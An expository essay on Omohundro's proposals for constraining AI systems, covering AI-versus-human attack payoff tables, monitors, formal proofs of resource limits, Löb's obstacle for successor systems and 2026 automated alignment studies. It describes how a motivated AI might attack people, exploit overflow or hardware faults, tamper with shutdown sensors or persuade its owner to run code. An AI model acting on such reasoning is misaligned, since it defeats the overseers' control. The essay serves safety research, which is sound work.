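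| Situation | Cooperate | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, 10% chance of victory | **60** | 10 |
| Stronger AI, 80% chance | 60 | **80** |
| Stronger AI, people offer better terms | **85** | 80 |
| Weak AI that expects people to destroy it | 5 | **10** |

The third row follows Shulman's proposal that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression, for example by promising it a larger share of what they produce together. The more powerful the AI is, the more people must offer. If it has a 99% chance of victory, cooperation must be worth at least 99 to it, almost everything it could take by force. People can offer that much only if the AI's demands are easy to satisfy.

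The last row shows why the promise has to be credible. If people notice that a weak AI is becoming dangerous, they have a reason to destroy it before it grows. An AI that expects this gains so little from cooperating that attacking is better, even with a 10% chance of victory. An AI that trusts people may cooperate now and attack once it is stronger, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later.

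Laws among AI systems improve people's odds against a harmful AI. An AI that would have an 80% chance of defeating people on their own might have only a 10% chance if several other AI systems had agreed to defend them. This works as long as no single system becomes stronger than the alliance and the allies still find the agreement worthwhile. If the AI systems could do better by dividing people's resources among themselves, they would need some further reason to honour the agreement.

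### Detection and exact laws

Stopping harmful systems early requires finding them, and Omohundro accepted that this suggests "pervasive surveillance", which he wanted to balance against freedom. He hoped that intelligent systems would make surveillance less intrusive by detecting precisely specified classes of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. One way would be a monitor that examines a machine's activity but can report only whether it matches a forbidden pattern. For example, the monitor would report to a chess robot's owner that the robot hadn't tried to break into a bank's computers, without revealing its games to anyone else.

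This is a good answer to the worry that enforcers would read everything, but errors would still do some harm. Suppose monitors watch a million machines, of which ten are dangerous, and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. They will flag about 1,000 harmless machines, a hundred for each dangerous one. If every alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, the global immune system will mostly shut down harmless machines. If people investigate first, they will invade the privacy of many innocent owners and give the dangerous machines more time.

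The monitor also needs an exact definition of dangerous behaviour. A ban on breaking into computers doesn't cover a robot that persuades an employee to give it a password. A robot under surveillance can look for such gaps in the law, just as the cash-machine robot found them in its own utility function. Johnston reports that Yampolskiy described a general consensus in 2013 that no set of rules can capture every situation, and that interactions between rules may create loopholes with devastating consequences.

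Johnston agrees that a short, fixed list like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics won't work. He proposes that AI systems follow the large and changing body of human law, which legislatures and courts would keep correcting. In 2009 he had suggested connecting every AI to a continually updated legal database, and thought such a system could easily use a 200-volume set of international law. Courts can interpret "reasonable care" without a complete definition, so vague terms cause fewer problems in law than in a utility function. But courts usually rule after the harm has occurred, which is acceptable for fraud or a traffic accident but much less so for a system that has used a loophole to gain more power than its enforcers.

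Law still requires less agreement than a utility function that includes all human values. Johnston quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2009 that what matters most in the long run is a "mutually acceptable law to keep the peace", not agreement on the right values. A chess robot and its neighbour can both accept a rule against theft without caring about the same things. But the rule is mutually acceptable only while the neighbour, or whoever protects him, poses a threat to the robot.

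## Proving that a system stays within set limits

Unlike a law, a limit on what the chess robot's program can do works even when nobody can catch and punish the robot, provided that the limit holds. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) called proof the best technique then available for guaranteeing safety and adopted the medical rule "First, do no harm".

### A proof about memory

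A limit on memory is simple enough to show how formal methods work. Suppose the chess robot's designer wants its program never to hold more than 1,000 blocks of memory. The program can get memory only from a small manager, which keeps a count of the blocks in use, starting at 0. When the program requests $n$ more blocks, the manager calculates the count plus $n$. If the sum is over 1,000, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise, it provides the blocks and saves the sum as the new count. When the program returns blocks, the manager subtracts their number from the count.

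Let $m_t$ be the count after $t$ operations. The specification, which is the exact statement to be proved, is

$$m_t\le 1000\quad\text{for every }t$$

The count starts at 0, so the limit holds at the beginning. Suppose it holds after $t$ operations. The next operation must be a granted request, a refusal or a return. The manager grants a request only after checking that the new count, $m_t+n$, is at most 1,000. A refusal leaves the count unchanged, and a return lowers it. The limit therefore still holds after $t+1$ operations. Since it holds at the start, it holds after every operation for as long as the program runs.

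The proof covers every sequence of requests, whereas a tester could try a million and still miss the one that breaks the limit. The proof also holds regardless of why the program requests memory, which is what Omohundro meant when he wrote that designers can, in principle, impose such constraints on a system whatever its utility function is.

Proofs about real software are too long to check by eye, so people write them in a formal language and have a computer check each step. According to Omohundro, most of these proof tools use first-order logic to encode set theory, category theory or type theory, and add notation suited to a particular kind of problem. The designer also needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the hardware, software or surroundings, and the proof holds only within that model. In the example, the model consists of a count, the manager's rules for changing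 it, and ordinary arithmetic.

### The properties Omohundro wanted proved

On his 2011 slides, Omohundro listed five properties that designers should prove about an early AI system. He didn't match them with particular drives, but the connections are fairly clear:

| Property | Drive it counters | Effect on the chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| It runs only on specified hardware | Making copies of itself | It can't move to other people's computers |
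| It uses only specified resources | Gathering resources | It can't exceed its memory, energy or money |
| It reliably shuts down in specified conditions | Protecting itself | It stops when its owner presses the button or its time is up |
| It limits self-improvement to specified types | Improving itself | It can reorganise its chess openings but not rewrite its memory manager |
| It starts no computation that violates the other four | Any of these drives, pursued through another program | It can't write a second program to break into a bank |

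The last property matters because a robot could obey the other four and still launch a program that obeys none of them.

None of the five properties directly counters the drive to keep the same goal. A robot with all five would still object to a utility function that values checkers. But if it reliably shuts down, its owner can turn it off and install a different program, so the objection matters less. Omohundro expected the constraints to reduce the harm from the drives mainly by preventing systems from gaining more resources.

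Omohundro wanted designers to prove these properties before the system ran. He thought they would at first have to restrict its surroundings severely, but he hoped people could eventually prove similar things about systems operating freely in the world. The abstract of his 2014 article describes the aim as "provably safe but limited" systems, and he treated the limits there as a feature of the early designs.

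### When the model is wrong

The proof about memory uses ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers have no upper limit, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the manager keeps its count in 10 bits, the largest number it can store is 1,023, and counting past that starts again from 0. Suppose the program is using 990 blocks and requests 40 more. The true total is 1,030, but the computer stores it as 6. Since 6 is less than 1,000, the manager grants the request. The program now holds 1,030 blocks, and because the stored count is 6, it can request another 994.

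Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof describes a machine with different arithmetic. If the designer had put 10-bit arithmetic in the formal model, the proof would have failed and she would have found the mistake. Omohundro made the general point in 2013 that theorems are "only as good as the models they are based on".

Every engineer who uses formal methods has this problem, but it is worse for a system that would gain from breaking its limits. An ordinary chess program that never asks for more than 20 blocks at once will never trigger the fault, because the sum can't exceed 1,020. The chess robot could win more games with more memory, so it has a reason to search for the fault and ask for exactly 40 blocks. Omohundro warned that a system with such a motive would try to enter states that the model describes inaccurately.

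He compared this to a familiar difficulty in cryptography. Researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine (a simulated computer) could steal a secret key from another on the same physical computer. Software kept the two apart, but they shared an instruction cache, a small, fast memory for instructions that the processor has recently used. The attacker recovered the key from traces that the victim's calculations left in the cache. A formal model that left out the shared cache would have allowed a valid proof that the key was safe.

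Omohundro called limits that a system is motivated to violate "adversarial constraints" and advised designers to avoid creating them. A more accurate model of a physical computer leaves fewer gaps to exploit, but nobody can be sure that the model includes everything that matters. A system with no reason to look for gaps is therefore safer.

### Combining a goal, a proof and a fallback

In 2012, Omohundro proposed a hybrid design that combines a goal that favours staying within the limit, an external proof that the limit holds, and built-in actions the system can fall back on.

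Suppose the extra memory would bring the robot five more wins, but the designer subtracts ten wins from its score if it ever holds more than 1,000 blocks. The robot then has no reason to exploit the fault in the counter. The designer doesn't need to know about the fault, because the penalty applies however the robot gets the extra memory.

Omohundro didn't think that such a goal would be enough without a proof. He pointed out that a system of limited ability might fail to find actions that comply, and that a constraint in a utility function depends on the system's own model of the world. If the robot's model counts memory on a rented server as the server's, the robot can use 5,000 blocks there and expect no penalty, even though the designer would consider this a violation. An external proof uses the designer's model, in which the rented blocks count, so it would show whether the program can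 send work to the server at all.

The goal and the proof therefore protect against different mistakes. Suppose the goal fails to discourage violations in one design out of ten, and the formal model has a gap the robot could exploit in one out of ten. If these mistakes are independent, both occur in only one design out of a hundred. But they probably aren't fully independent, since a designer who forgets about rented servers may leave them out of both the utility function and the formal model.

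The fallback handles situations that neither the goal nor the plan covers. Omohundro's main example was a system that turns itself off if any measurement of its surroundings is outside tight bounds. One way to build this is to leave the robot's planner unrestricted and have a much smaller program check each action it proposes against a list of permitted actions. If the action isn't on the list, or if a measurement is out of bounds, the small program carries out the fallback instead. The designer then only has to prove properties of the small program, however complicated the planner is.

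Tight bounds can cause needless shutdowns. If a system monitors 100 measurements and each strays outside its bounds once in 10,000 hours for harmless reasons, the system will turn itself off about every 100 hours, or 88 times a year. That is a nuisance in a chess robot and much worse in something people rely on. The fallback must also be safe, and turning off would be dangerous for an aeroplane in flight.

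The hybrid design still needs the robot to accept its limits, which proved surprisingly hard to ensure in earlier attempts to change a utility function. A robot that wants to keep playing, for instance, has a reason to tamper with the sensors that would trigger a shutdown. But the design relies less on the utility function than a penalty alone does. In the cash-machine example, the robot responded to each penalty by turning to another crime. If a proof rules out most alternatives, an imperfect penalty may be enough to discourage the rest.

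### Thompson's compiler and small proof checkers

A proof about a program normally concerns its source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates this text into the machine code that the computer runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the UNIX operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how an attacker could exploit the difference between source code and machine code.

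The attacker first alters the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles UNIX. He then makes it recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After that, he can remove every trace of the attack from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source code with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Omohundro noted that someone could prove the source code of both UNIX and the compiler correct while the security hole remained.

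A proof about one layer of a computer is therefore not enough, and Omohundro wanted formal methods to establish trust at every level. But the programs that check the proofs are also software, and an attacker could corrupt them too. He answered that a proof checker can be very small. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. However the proof was found, a program only has to go down the list and compare each statement with the rules to check it.

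People can therefore write a checker directly for a particular machine, without using a compiler, and inspect it by hand. They can then use it to check a proof about a compiler's machine code, use that compiler to translate an operating system, and continue upwards to the chess program. Omohundro called this a "hierarchy of trust". A trustworthy checker also allows people to accept a proof from a source they don't trust. The chess robot itself could write a 10,000-page proof that an upgrade was safe, and the checker would reject it if any step was invalid.

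This answers Thompson convincingly, with two qualifications. The checker still runs on a physical chip, which someone might have tampered with. The checker can also confirm only that a proof shows the system meets its specification. If the specification limits memory but omits rented servers, the robot can still use those servers even when the proof is flawless.

### Verified software by 2014

By the time of Omohundro's proposals, programmers had proved substantial properties of real software. The best-known example was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its proof shows that the code always follows its specification. As the seL4 project explains, this also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as memory leaks and buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the space reserved for it).

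The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

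At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years. This estimate is too high, because the 25 years included new research and new tools, but it shows why nobody expected to verify every program in full. Klein, one of the project's researchers, outlined how a verified kernel could support proofs about the safety and security of systems with about a million lines. A reliable kernel can keep the parts of a system separate, so that a fault in one can't spread to those that matter for safety.

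This arrangement suits Omohundro's list well. A kernel already decides how much memory each program gets and which hardware it can use, so the period's methods could handle a property like a limit of 1,000 blocks. They were much further from proving that a robot wouldn't harm its neighbour.

The kernel's proof also left much to trust, since *seL4* assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were all correct. Thompson's attack on the compiler would still have worked. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler, addressed this weakness with a proof, tens of thousands of lines long, that the code it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. But the proof covered CompCert's own source code, which an unverified compiler had to translate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) later described proofs for seL4 that reached the machine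 code itself.

When verified software changes, its proof must be updated too. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that their team had kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements and design changed, and that they knew of no other proof on this scale with such a history. An AI system that improves itself would need these updates much more often. Each time it rewrote part of its code, someone or something would have to repair the proof before the new version could run.

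### Why guarantees about physical machines are probabilistic

A proof can show that a program never exceeds its limit in the formal model, but a physical computer doesn't always behave like the model. Omohundro's example was a cosmic ray that changes a bit in a computer's memory. The memory manager stores the number 990 as 1111011110. If a cosmic ray changes the leftmost bit to 0, the count becomes 478. The manager will then grant another 522 blocks, and the program will hold 1,512.

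Omohundro concluded that the best anyone can do for a physical system is to set a strict upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome. Whether a limit is strict enough depends on how many systems there are and how long they run. Suppose that each system has a one-in-a-billion chance of violating its constraints in any hour, and that 10,000 of them run all year. The expected number of violations per year is

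$$10^{-9}\times 10{,}000\times 8{,}760\approx 0.09$$

This is about one violation every 11 years, or a chance of about 58% of at least one in ten years. With a million systems, there would be about nine violations a year. These figures are excellent if a violation means that a chess program gets some extra memory for an afternoon, but even one may be too many if it means that a system escapes and copies itself across the internet.

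Engineers can reduce the probability of error by duplicating parts. In the 1950s, John von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable components. The Univac I, an early vacuum-tube computer, performed every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit makes one error in a million calculations, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same calculation about once in a trillion.

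But an AI system that wants to break its limits can make such figures unreliable. Omohundro warned that it would try to change the physical probabilities, for example by pushing the hardware out of thermal equilibrium. If the robot overheated its memory and made errors a thousand times more common, the 10,000 systems would produce about 88 violations a year instead of 0.09. Duplication wouldn't help much if the robot could interfere with both copies. The motive to break the limits therefore matters as much in hardware as in software.

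Omohundro's view of existing hardware became somewhat more favourable. In 2011 he wrote that it wasn't designed for accurate formal modelling. In 2013 he thought it was probably reliable enough to give high confidence in purely computational systems, but he expected much more difficulty with systems that act in the physical world. He suggested that future machines might be easier to constrain if they were "eutactic", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for machines in which the position of each atom and each chemical bond is specified exactly, because they would be more like computer programs. He thought people would probably need help from intelligent systems even to say what the safety constraints should be for uncontrolled surroundings.

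### Whether the design answers the 2008 argument

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described it as hopeless to try to keep AI systems from improving themselves. He said there were "a million ways to get around constraints" and compared blocking them to whacking moles. Oddly, three years later he proposed constraints on self-improvement.

In 2008 Omohundro was considering a powerful system behind an ordinary barrier, which blocks only the escape routes its designer has thought of. A proof doesn't require the designer to list those routes. The proof about memory, for example, covers every possible sequence of requests, including ones that a cleverer program might invent. Omohundro still accepted that systems would improve themselves, and wanted only to limit the improvements to specified types. He intended to start with systems that had limited hardware and resources.

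In 2008 Omohundro described ways a system might get around a barrier to self-improvement, and the later design can be checked against them. The system might alter the software environment in which it runs, which should be impossible if designers have verified that environment, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. It might build a second agent to carry out the forbidden improvements, but the rule about starting other computations covers this. It might instead add an extra layer of software to carry them out. Such a layer may get past a badly worded limit on self-improvement, but it would still have to run within the fixed memory and energy, which would limit how much it could improve the robot.

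The remaining route in Omohundro's 2008 paper was to persuade or trick a human operator. Suppose the chess robot tells its owner that he could make a fortune by running a certain program on his laptop, and he runs it. It isn't clear that the robot "initiated" this computation in the sense of the 2011 slides. To rule out such cases, the formal model would have to describe how people respond to what the robot tells them, which nobody knows how to do.

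A designer can reduce a robot's opportunities to persuade people by limiting what it communicates. A robot that can only announce legal chess moves has almost no such opportunity, while one that gives financial advice has plenty. The later design is therefore a fairly good answer to the 2008 argument for a weak system with little to say to people, but a poor one for a system that is useful because it gives advice or acts in the world, unless that system also has a goal that makes it unwilling to deceive its owner.

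### Doubts about proof before 2015

Goertzel and Pitt gave three reasons in 2012 for doubting that anyone could prove an AI system to be friendly to humanity, though they said they would love to be proven wrong. The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the system's physical surroundings, it would need a formal description of those too, and physics still lacked a complete and consistent theory.

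These are strong objections to a proof of friendliness, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2006, but Omohundro's early properties are much more modest. Defining a limit of 1,000 blocks of memory requires no theory of morality, and the mathematics in the example is elementary. The objection about physical surroundings is harder to avoid, since even a memory limit depends on how the chip behaves, and it becomes more serious as the system does more outside its computer.

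Hibbard raised a related difficulty for proofs about agents in the real world. He had proved that an ideal agent able to modify itself would keep its decision rule unchanged. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly, judges its future actions by the same rule, never acts at random, and is affected by the world only through what it observes. The agent he proposed meets none of these conditions. It has to approximate, learns the value of its actions from experience, may act at random to keep rivals from predicting it, and runs on a computer that someone could damage.

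Hibbard expected similar trouble with any system that reasons by proof. Such a system has limited observations and computing power, and it must start with some arbitrary assumptions about which worlds are likely, so whatever it proves about its surroundings holds only with some probability. Rules can also be impossible to obey. A system told "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" cannot comply if the only way to stop a murderer is to kill him. The designer might change the rule to minimising the number of deaths, but a limited agent can do that only approximately, so it is again difficult to prove how it will behave. Hibbard also thought that the certainty of logic-based systems came with an inefficiency that prevented intelligent behaviour, and noted that the recent successes in AI had come from statistical learning.

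The usual reply is that a proof can raise confidence without providing certainty. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1% chance that her program will exceed its limit, with 0.9 percentage points coming from possible programming mistakes and 0.1 from possible mistakes in her model of the machine. A proof that rules out the programming mistakes reduces the risk to 0.1%. Omohundro had claimed only greater confidence for physical systems, so Hibbard's objection to certainty doesn't refute him. The objection does suggest that proofs will reduce risk less when most of it comes from possible mistakes in a model of the outside world, as it would for Hibbard's agent.

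Hibbard proposed estimating and reducing the risk. A system would at first only observe the world and build a model of it, while simpler and safer AI systems acted. Its designers would let it act only once they estimated that the errors in its model were below a set threshold. They would also test a proposed AI in a simulated world, with a utility function that referred only to the simulation. To keep the AI from influencing them, they would wait until the simulation had finished before examining the future it had tried to bring about.

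He wanted even designs that came with a purported proof to be tested. The fault in the memory manager's counter did not show up in the proof, which used ordinary arithmetic, but anyone who ran the manager on the real machine and asked for 40 blocks when 990 were in use would discover it.

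## The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

People can prove on their own that a system will stay within a memory limit, but Omohundro doubted that they could make much more capable systems safe without help from AI. On his 2011 slides he wrote that safety design has many subtleties and needs deeper analysis as systems get smarter. People would probably also need powerful AI to design the laws and defences that protect them from harmful systems. Omohundro called this a "conundrum", because the technology that could solve the problem might also cause it.

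Omohundro's solution, the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, is to build AI systems in stages. Each system has limits that make it provably safe, and each helps build a more powerful and less limited successor. In 2013, he compared this to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable because its stones press against one another, but a half-built one is unstable, so ancient builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand by itself. The wooden form represents the early AI systems, and the arch represents the technology and institutions that would let people live safely alongside less restricted systems.

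The comparison also suggests a risk. An arch built on a crooked form will be crooked. Similarly, if an early system misunderstands what people value, the laws and successors it helps to design will reflect the mistake, and switching off the system won't correct them.

### The roadmap

The 2011 slides call the first system $S_1$. It would run on standard hardware, with the provable limits on resources, shutdown and self-improvement already described. Its job would be to design:

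- a "global immune system" against harmful AI systems
- a social contract for advanced AI systems
- utility functions that represent human values
- hardware for the next system, $S_2$, that engineers can model more accurately
- $S_2$ itself, with fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees

$S_2$ would then improve these designs and design $S_3$, and so on. The slides don't give a number of stages or a test for when to stop.

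$S_2$ could have fewer constraints than $S_1$ and still have stronger guarantees. Suppose $S_1$ runs for a week on an ordinary computer with no network connection, and its designers can prove only that its chance of breaking a limit is below one in a million per hour. Over 168 hours, the risk is below about 0.017%. $S_2$ runs for a year in a data centre and can use the internet, but its chips are much easier to model, so its designers can prove that the chance is below one in a billion per hour. Over 8,760 hours, the risk is below about 0.0009%, roughly a twentieth of the bound for $S_1$.

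$S_2$ is therefore less likely to break its limits, but it has fewer of them. The proof may cover how many computers $S_2$ uses but not what it does to people through the internet. To be safer overall, $S_2$ would also need better goals or a proof about its effects on the world. Omohundro hoped that $S_1$ would help with both.

Omohundro also expected the infrastructure around AI systems to need work. In 2012 he wrote that the internet was notoriously vulnerable and would probably need a formally verified redesign. By late 2014, he wanted a trusted infrastructure that also covered identity, money, voting and manufacturing.

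The strategy depends on five claims:

- Limited systems can do enough useful work.
- People can prove that the limits hold.
- Each system can help to prove that its successor is safe.
- People settle the necessary values and laws before they relax the limits.
- Nobody builds a dangerous unrestricted system first.

### Whether limited systems are useful enough

Omohundro argued in 2012 that intentionally limited systems could still be far more powerful than the AI of the time. Chess gives some support for this, since a program on one laptop, with no network connection and no money, can beat every human player. Designing a chip or searching for a proof also takes a lot of calculation but little action in the world. $S_1$ could receive a specification, work on it for a week and print the result.

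An isolated system is less suited to the other tasks. To model human values, $S_1$ would need a lot of evidence about people and might have to ask them questions. To design an immune system, it would need current information about networks and attacks. Its owners would therefore be tempted to relax its limits before $S_2$ was ready.

By 2026, AI systems were doing some safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that frontier models were helping to develop their successors. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AI agents that outperformed human researchers in studying how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' problem resembles the one $S_1$ would face with $S_2$. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures in language models, including political bias and sycophancy (telling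 users what they want to hear), with minimal human intervention.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described a larger test in August 2026, in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

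On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

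For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

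The agents worked under limits somewhat like those Omohundro wanted for $S_1$. They had a fixed amount of computing, couldn't reach the hidden test data, and needed approval for each program before it ran. But nobody proved that these limits held. The operating system protected the test data, and the monitor that approved programs was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. The study also reported test results for the retrained models, but no proof that any of them was safe.

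The study is good evidence that limited systems can do useful safety work when success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose faults that met this condition partly because automated research is riskier where flawed human judgement can miss errors. By that standard, searching for proofs is a suitable task for $S_1$, because a checker rejects invalid ones, while writing a utility function for humanity is much less suitable.

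If $S_1$ consists of many cooperating agents, tests on one of them may also be misleading. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

### Proofs for larger and freer systems

People could probably prove the limits on $S_1$, since the seL4 team had proved comparable properties of an operating-system kernel before 2014. Later systems would be much larger, but $S_1$ could take over most of the work by searching for proofs that people then check. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which traces its approach partly to Omohundro's 2013 paper, similarly predicts that advances in automated theorem proving will make building provably safe systems increasingly routine.

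More proving power helps only when there is a precisely defined property to prove, such as a memory limit. Once $S_3$ can send emails or run a laboratory, the designers need a formal model of how its emails affect readers or what its chemicals do outside the flask. Omohundro's plan relies on $S_1$ and $S_2$ to help produce such models, but people would still have to judge whether the models are accurate.

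On the 2011 slides, the creator of a system produces the proofs about it. People create $S_1$, which largely creates $S_2$. By $S_5$ or $S_6$, people may no longer understand how the newest system works, so its predecessor would have to judge whether it is safe. A theorem in mathematical logic limits how a system can make that judgement.

### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* is about how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep similar goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that rely on proof.

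Suppose $S_1$ may take an action only if it can prove in a proof system $T$ that the action is safe. $S_1$ is considering building $S_2$, which would follow the same rule but find proofs much faster. Building $S_2$ is an action, so $S_1$ must first prove that whatever $S_2$ does will be safe.

Let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ contains a proof of $\varphi$". $S_1$ knows that $S_2$ will take an action $b$ only if $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$ is true. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, it needs

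$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)\rightarrow\text{Safe}(b)$$

This looks harmless, since it means only that if there is a proof that the action is safe, then the action is safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any proof system able to do basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if }T\text{ proves }\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\text{ then }T\text{ proves }\varphi$$

So $T$ can establish that a proof of $\varphi$ would be correct only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

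The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$, or roughly, "If there is a proof of this sentence, then $\varphi$." Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Then:

1. $T$ proves that $\psi$ implies $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. It can also prove that this proof exists. Hence $T$ proves that if there is a proof of $\psi$, there is a proof of $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$.
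2. $T$ proves that if there is a proof of $\psi$, there is also a proof of $\Box\psi$, because confirming that a proof exists is a matter of arithmetic.
3. Combining these results, $T$ proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
4. With the assumption, this gives $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$.
5. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$.
6. Since $T$ has proved $\psi$, it can prove $\Box\psi$. Step 4 then gives $\varphi$.

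If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the theorem means that any system able to prove "a proof of 0 = 1 would be correct" can also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent proof system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are correct.

$S_1$ can therefore approve $S_2$ only if it can already prove that every action $S_2$ might take under the rule is safe. But $S_2$ was meant to find proofs and actions that $S_1$ hadn't worked out. This difficulty is called the "Löbian obstacle". $S_2$ may still be safe, but $S_1$ can't prove it this way. The obstacle remains for reasoners with limited memory and time, because a version of the theorem holds for them too.

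### Ways around the obstacle

One partial solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. A system that uses $T_{10}$ can trust the proofs of a successor that uses $T_9$, which can trust one that uses $T_8$. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no proof system has to assume that everything it proves is true.

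Ten levels are enough for ten handovers. The loss of strength would probably matter little, because proofs about software seldom need such assumptions. But an AI system that rewrites itself thousands of times a day would soon use up its levels, and the last system in the chain couldn't approve a successor. It also seems backwards for each system to be able to prove less than its predecessor when it is more capable in every other respect.

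Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a construction that avoids a fixed last level. A system can accept its successor's conclusions with an unspecified number, $\kappa$, reduced by one. Because $\kappa$ has no set value, every successor can have the same rules. They showed that an agent can overcome the obstacle this way, but considered the problem of how a rational agent should trust itself only partly solved.

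Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) began to fill this gap. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts a later decision-maker if the agent wouldn't prefer to modify that decision-maker given the chance. A set of properties is said to tile if the agent's earlier decisions show this trust towards its later ones.

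Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. They assume that its success depends only on how it behaves, not on whether it modifies itself. So for every plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behavior without it, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes all its decisions at the start, so it never has to trust a later one, whereas $S_1$ would need to trust decisions that it couldn't predict.

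An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $r$ to its other choice being red, pressing red is worth $5r$ and pressing green $10(1-r)$, so it presses red when $r$ is above two-thirds. An agent that expects itself to press red may therefore get only $5, and it would gain from modifying itself to press green.

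Demski and colleagues prove that if an agent never falls into such traps, it doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones. They present their results as preliminary sketches and say theorems of this kind are far from giving significant practical advice.

A complete theorem would still provide only part of what Omohundro needed because it would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, as would Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal. Demski and colleagues note that a desirable property is unlikely to tile on its own. For example, a limit on memory lasts only if whatever makes the agent keep the limit also lasts.

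### A fixed external checker

Omohundro's 2014 slides mention "doers and checkers". In his strategy, $S_1$ doesn't have to rely on $S_2$'s reasoning, because it can produce a proof about $S_2$'s program and give it to a small checker that people have inspected. Most of the limits he listed can be proved this way. The proof about memory, for instance, depends on the memory manager, not on how the chess program reaches its decisions, so $S_2$ could be far cleverer than $S_1$ without affecting the proof.

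Löb's theorem seems to be an obstacle again when $S_2$ builds $S_3$. Suppose $S_2$ must follow a rule that it may start another program only if the checker accepts a proof that the program obeys the limits. $S_1$ can prove that $S_2$ follows this rule by examining its code. Because the rule concerns what the checker accepts, $S_1$ doesn't have to prove that everything the checker accepts is true. $S_3$ and $S_4$ can follow the same rule, and each can prove that its successor does.

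People then supply the missing step by trusting that the checker's proof system is correct. This is a fairly modest assumption if the checker uses standard set theory, which mathematicians have relied on for about a century without finding a contradiction. *Provably safe AI*, which discusses the later work with Max Tegmark, describes the goal as an "absolute foundation of trust". It also recommends a security mindset in which developers treat advanced AI systems as possible adversaries, which is another reason not to let each system judge its successor informally.

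The fixed checker therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle for limits that people can specify exactly. However, a later system can't use the checker to justify replacing the checker's proof system with a stronger one, because this would require the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The checker will also reject a safe successor if nobody can prove that it is safe.

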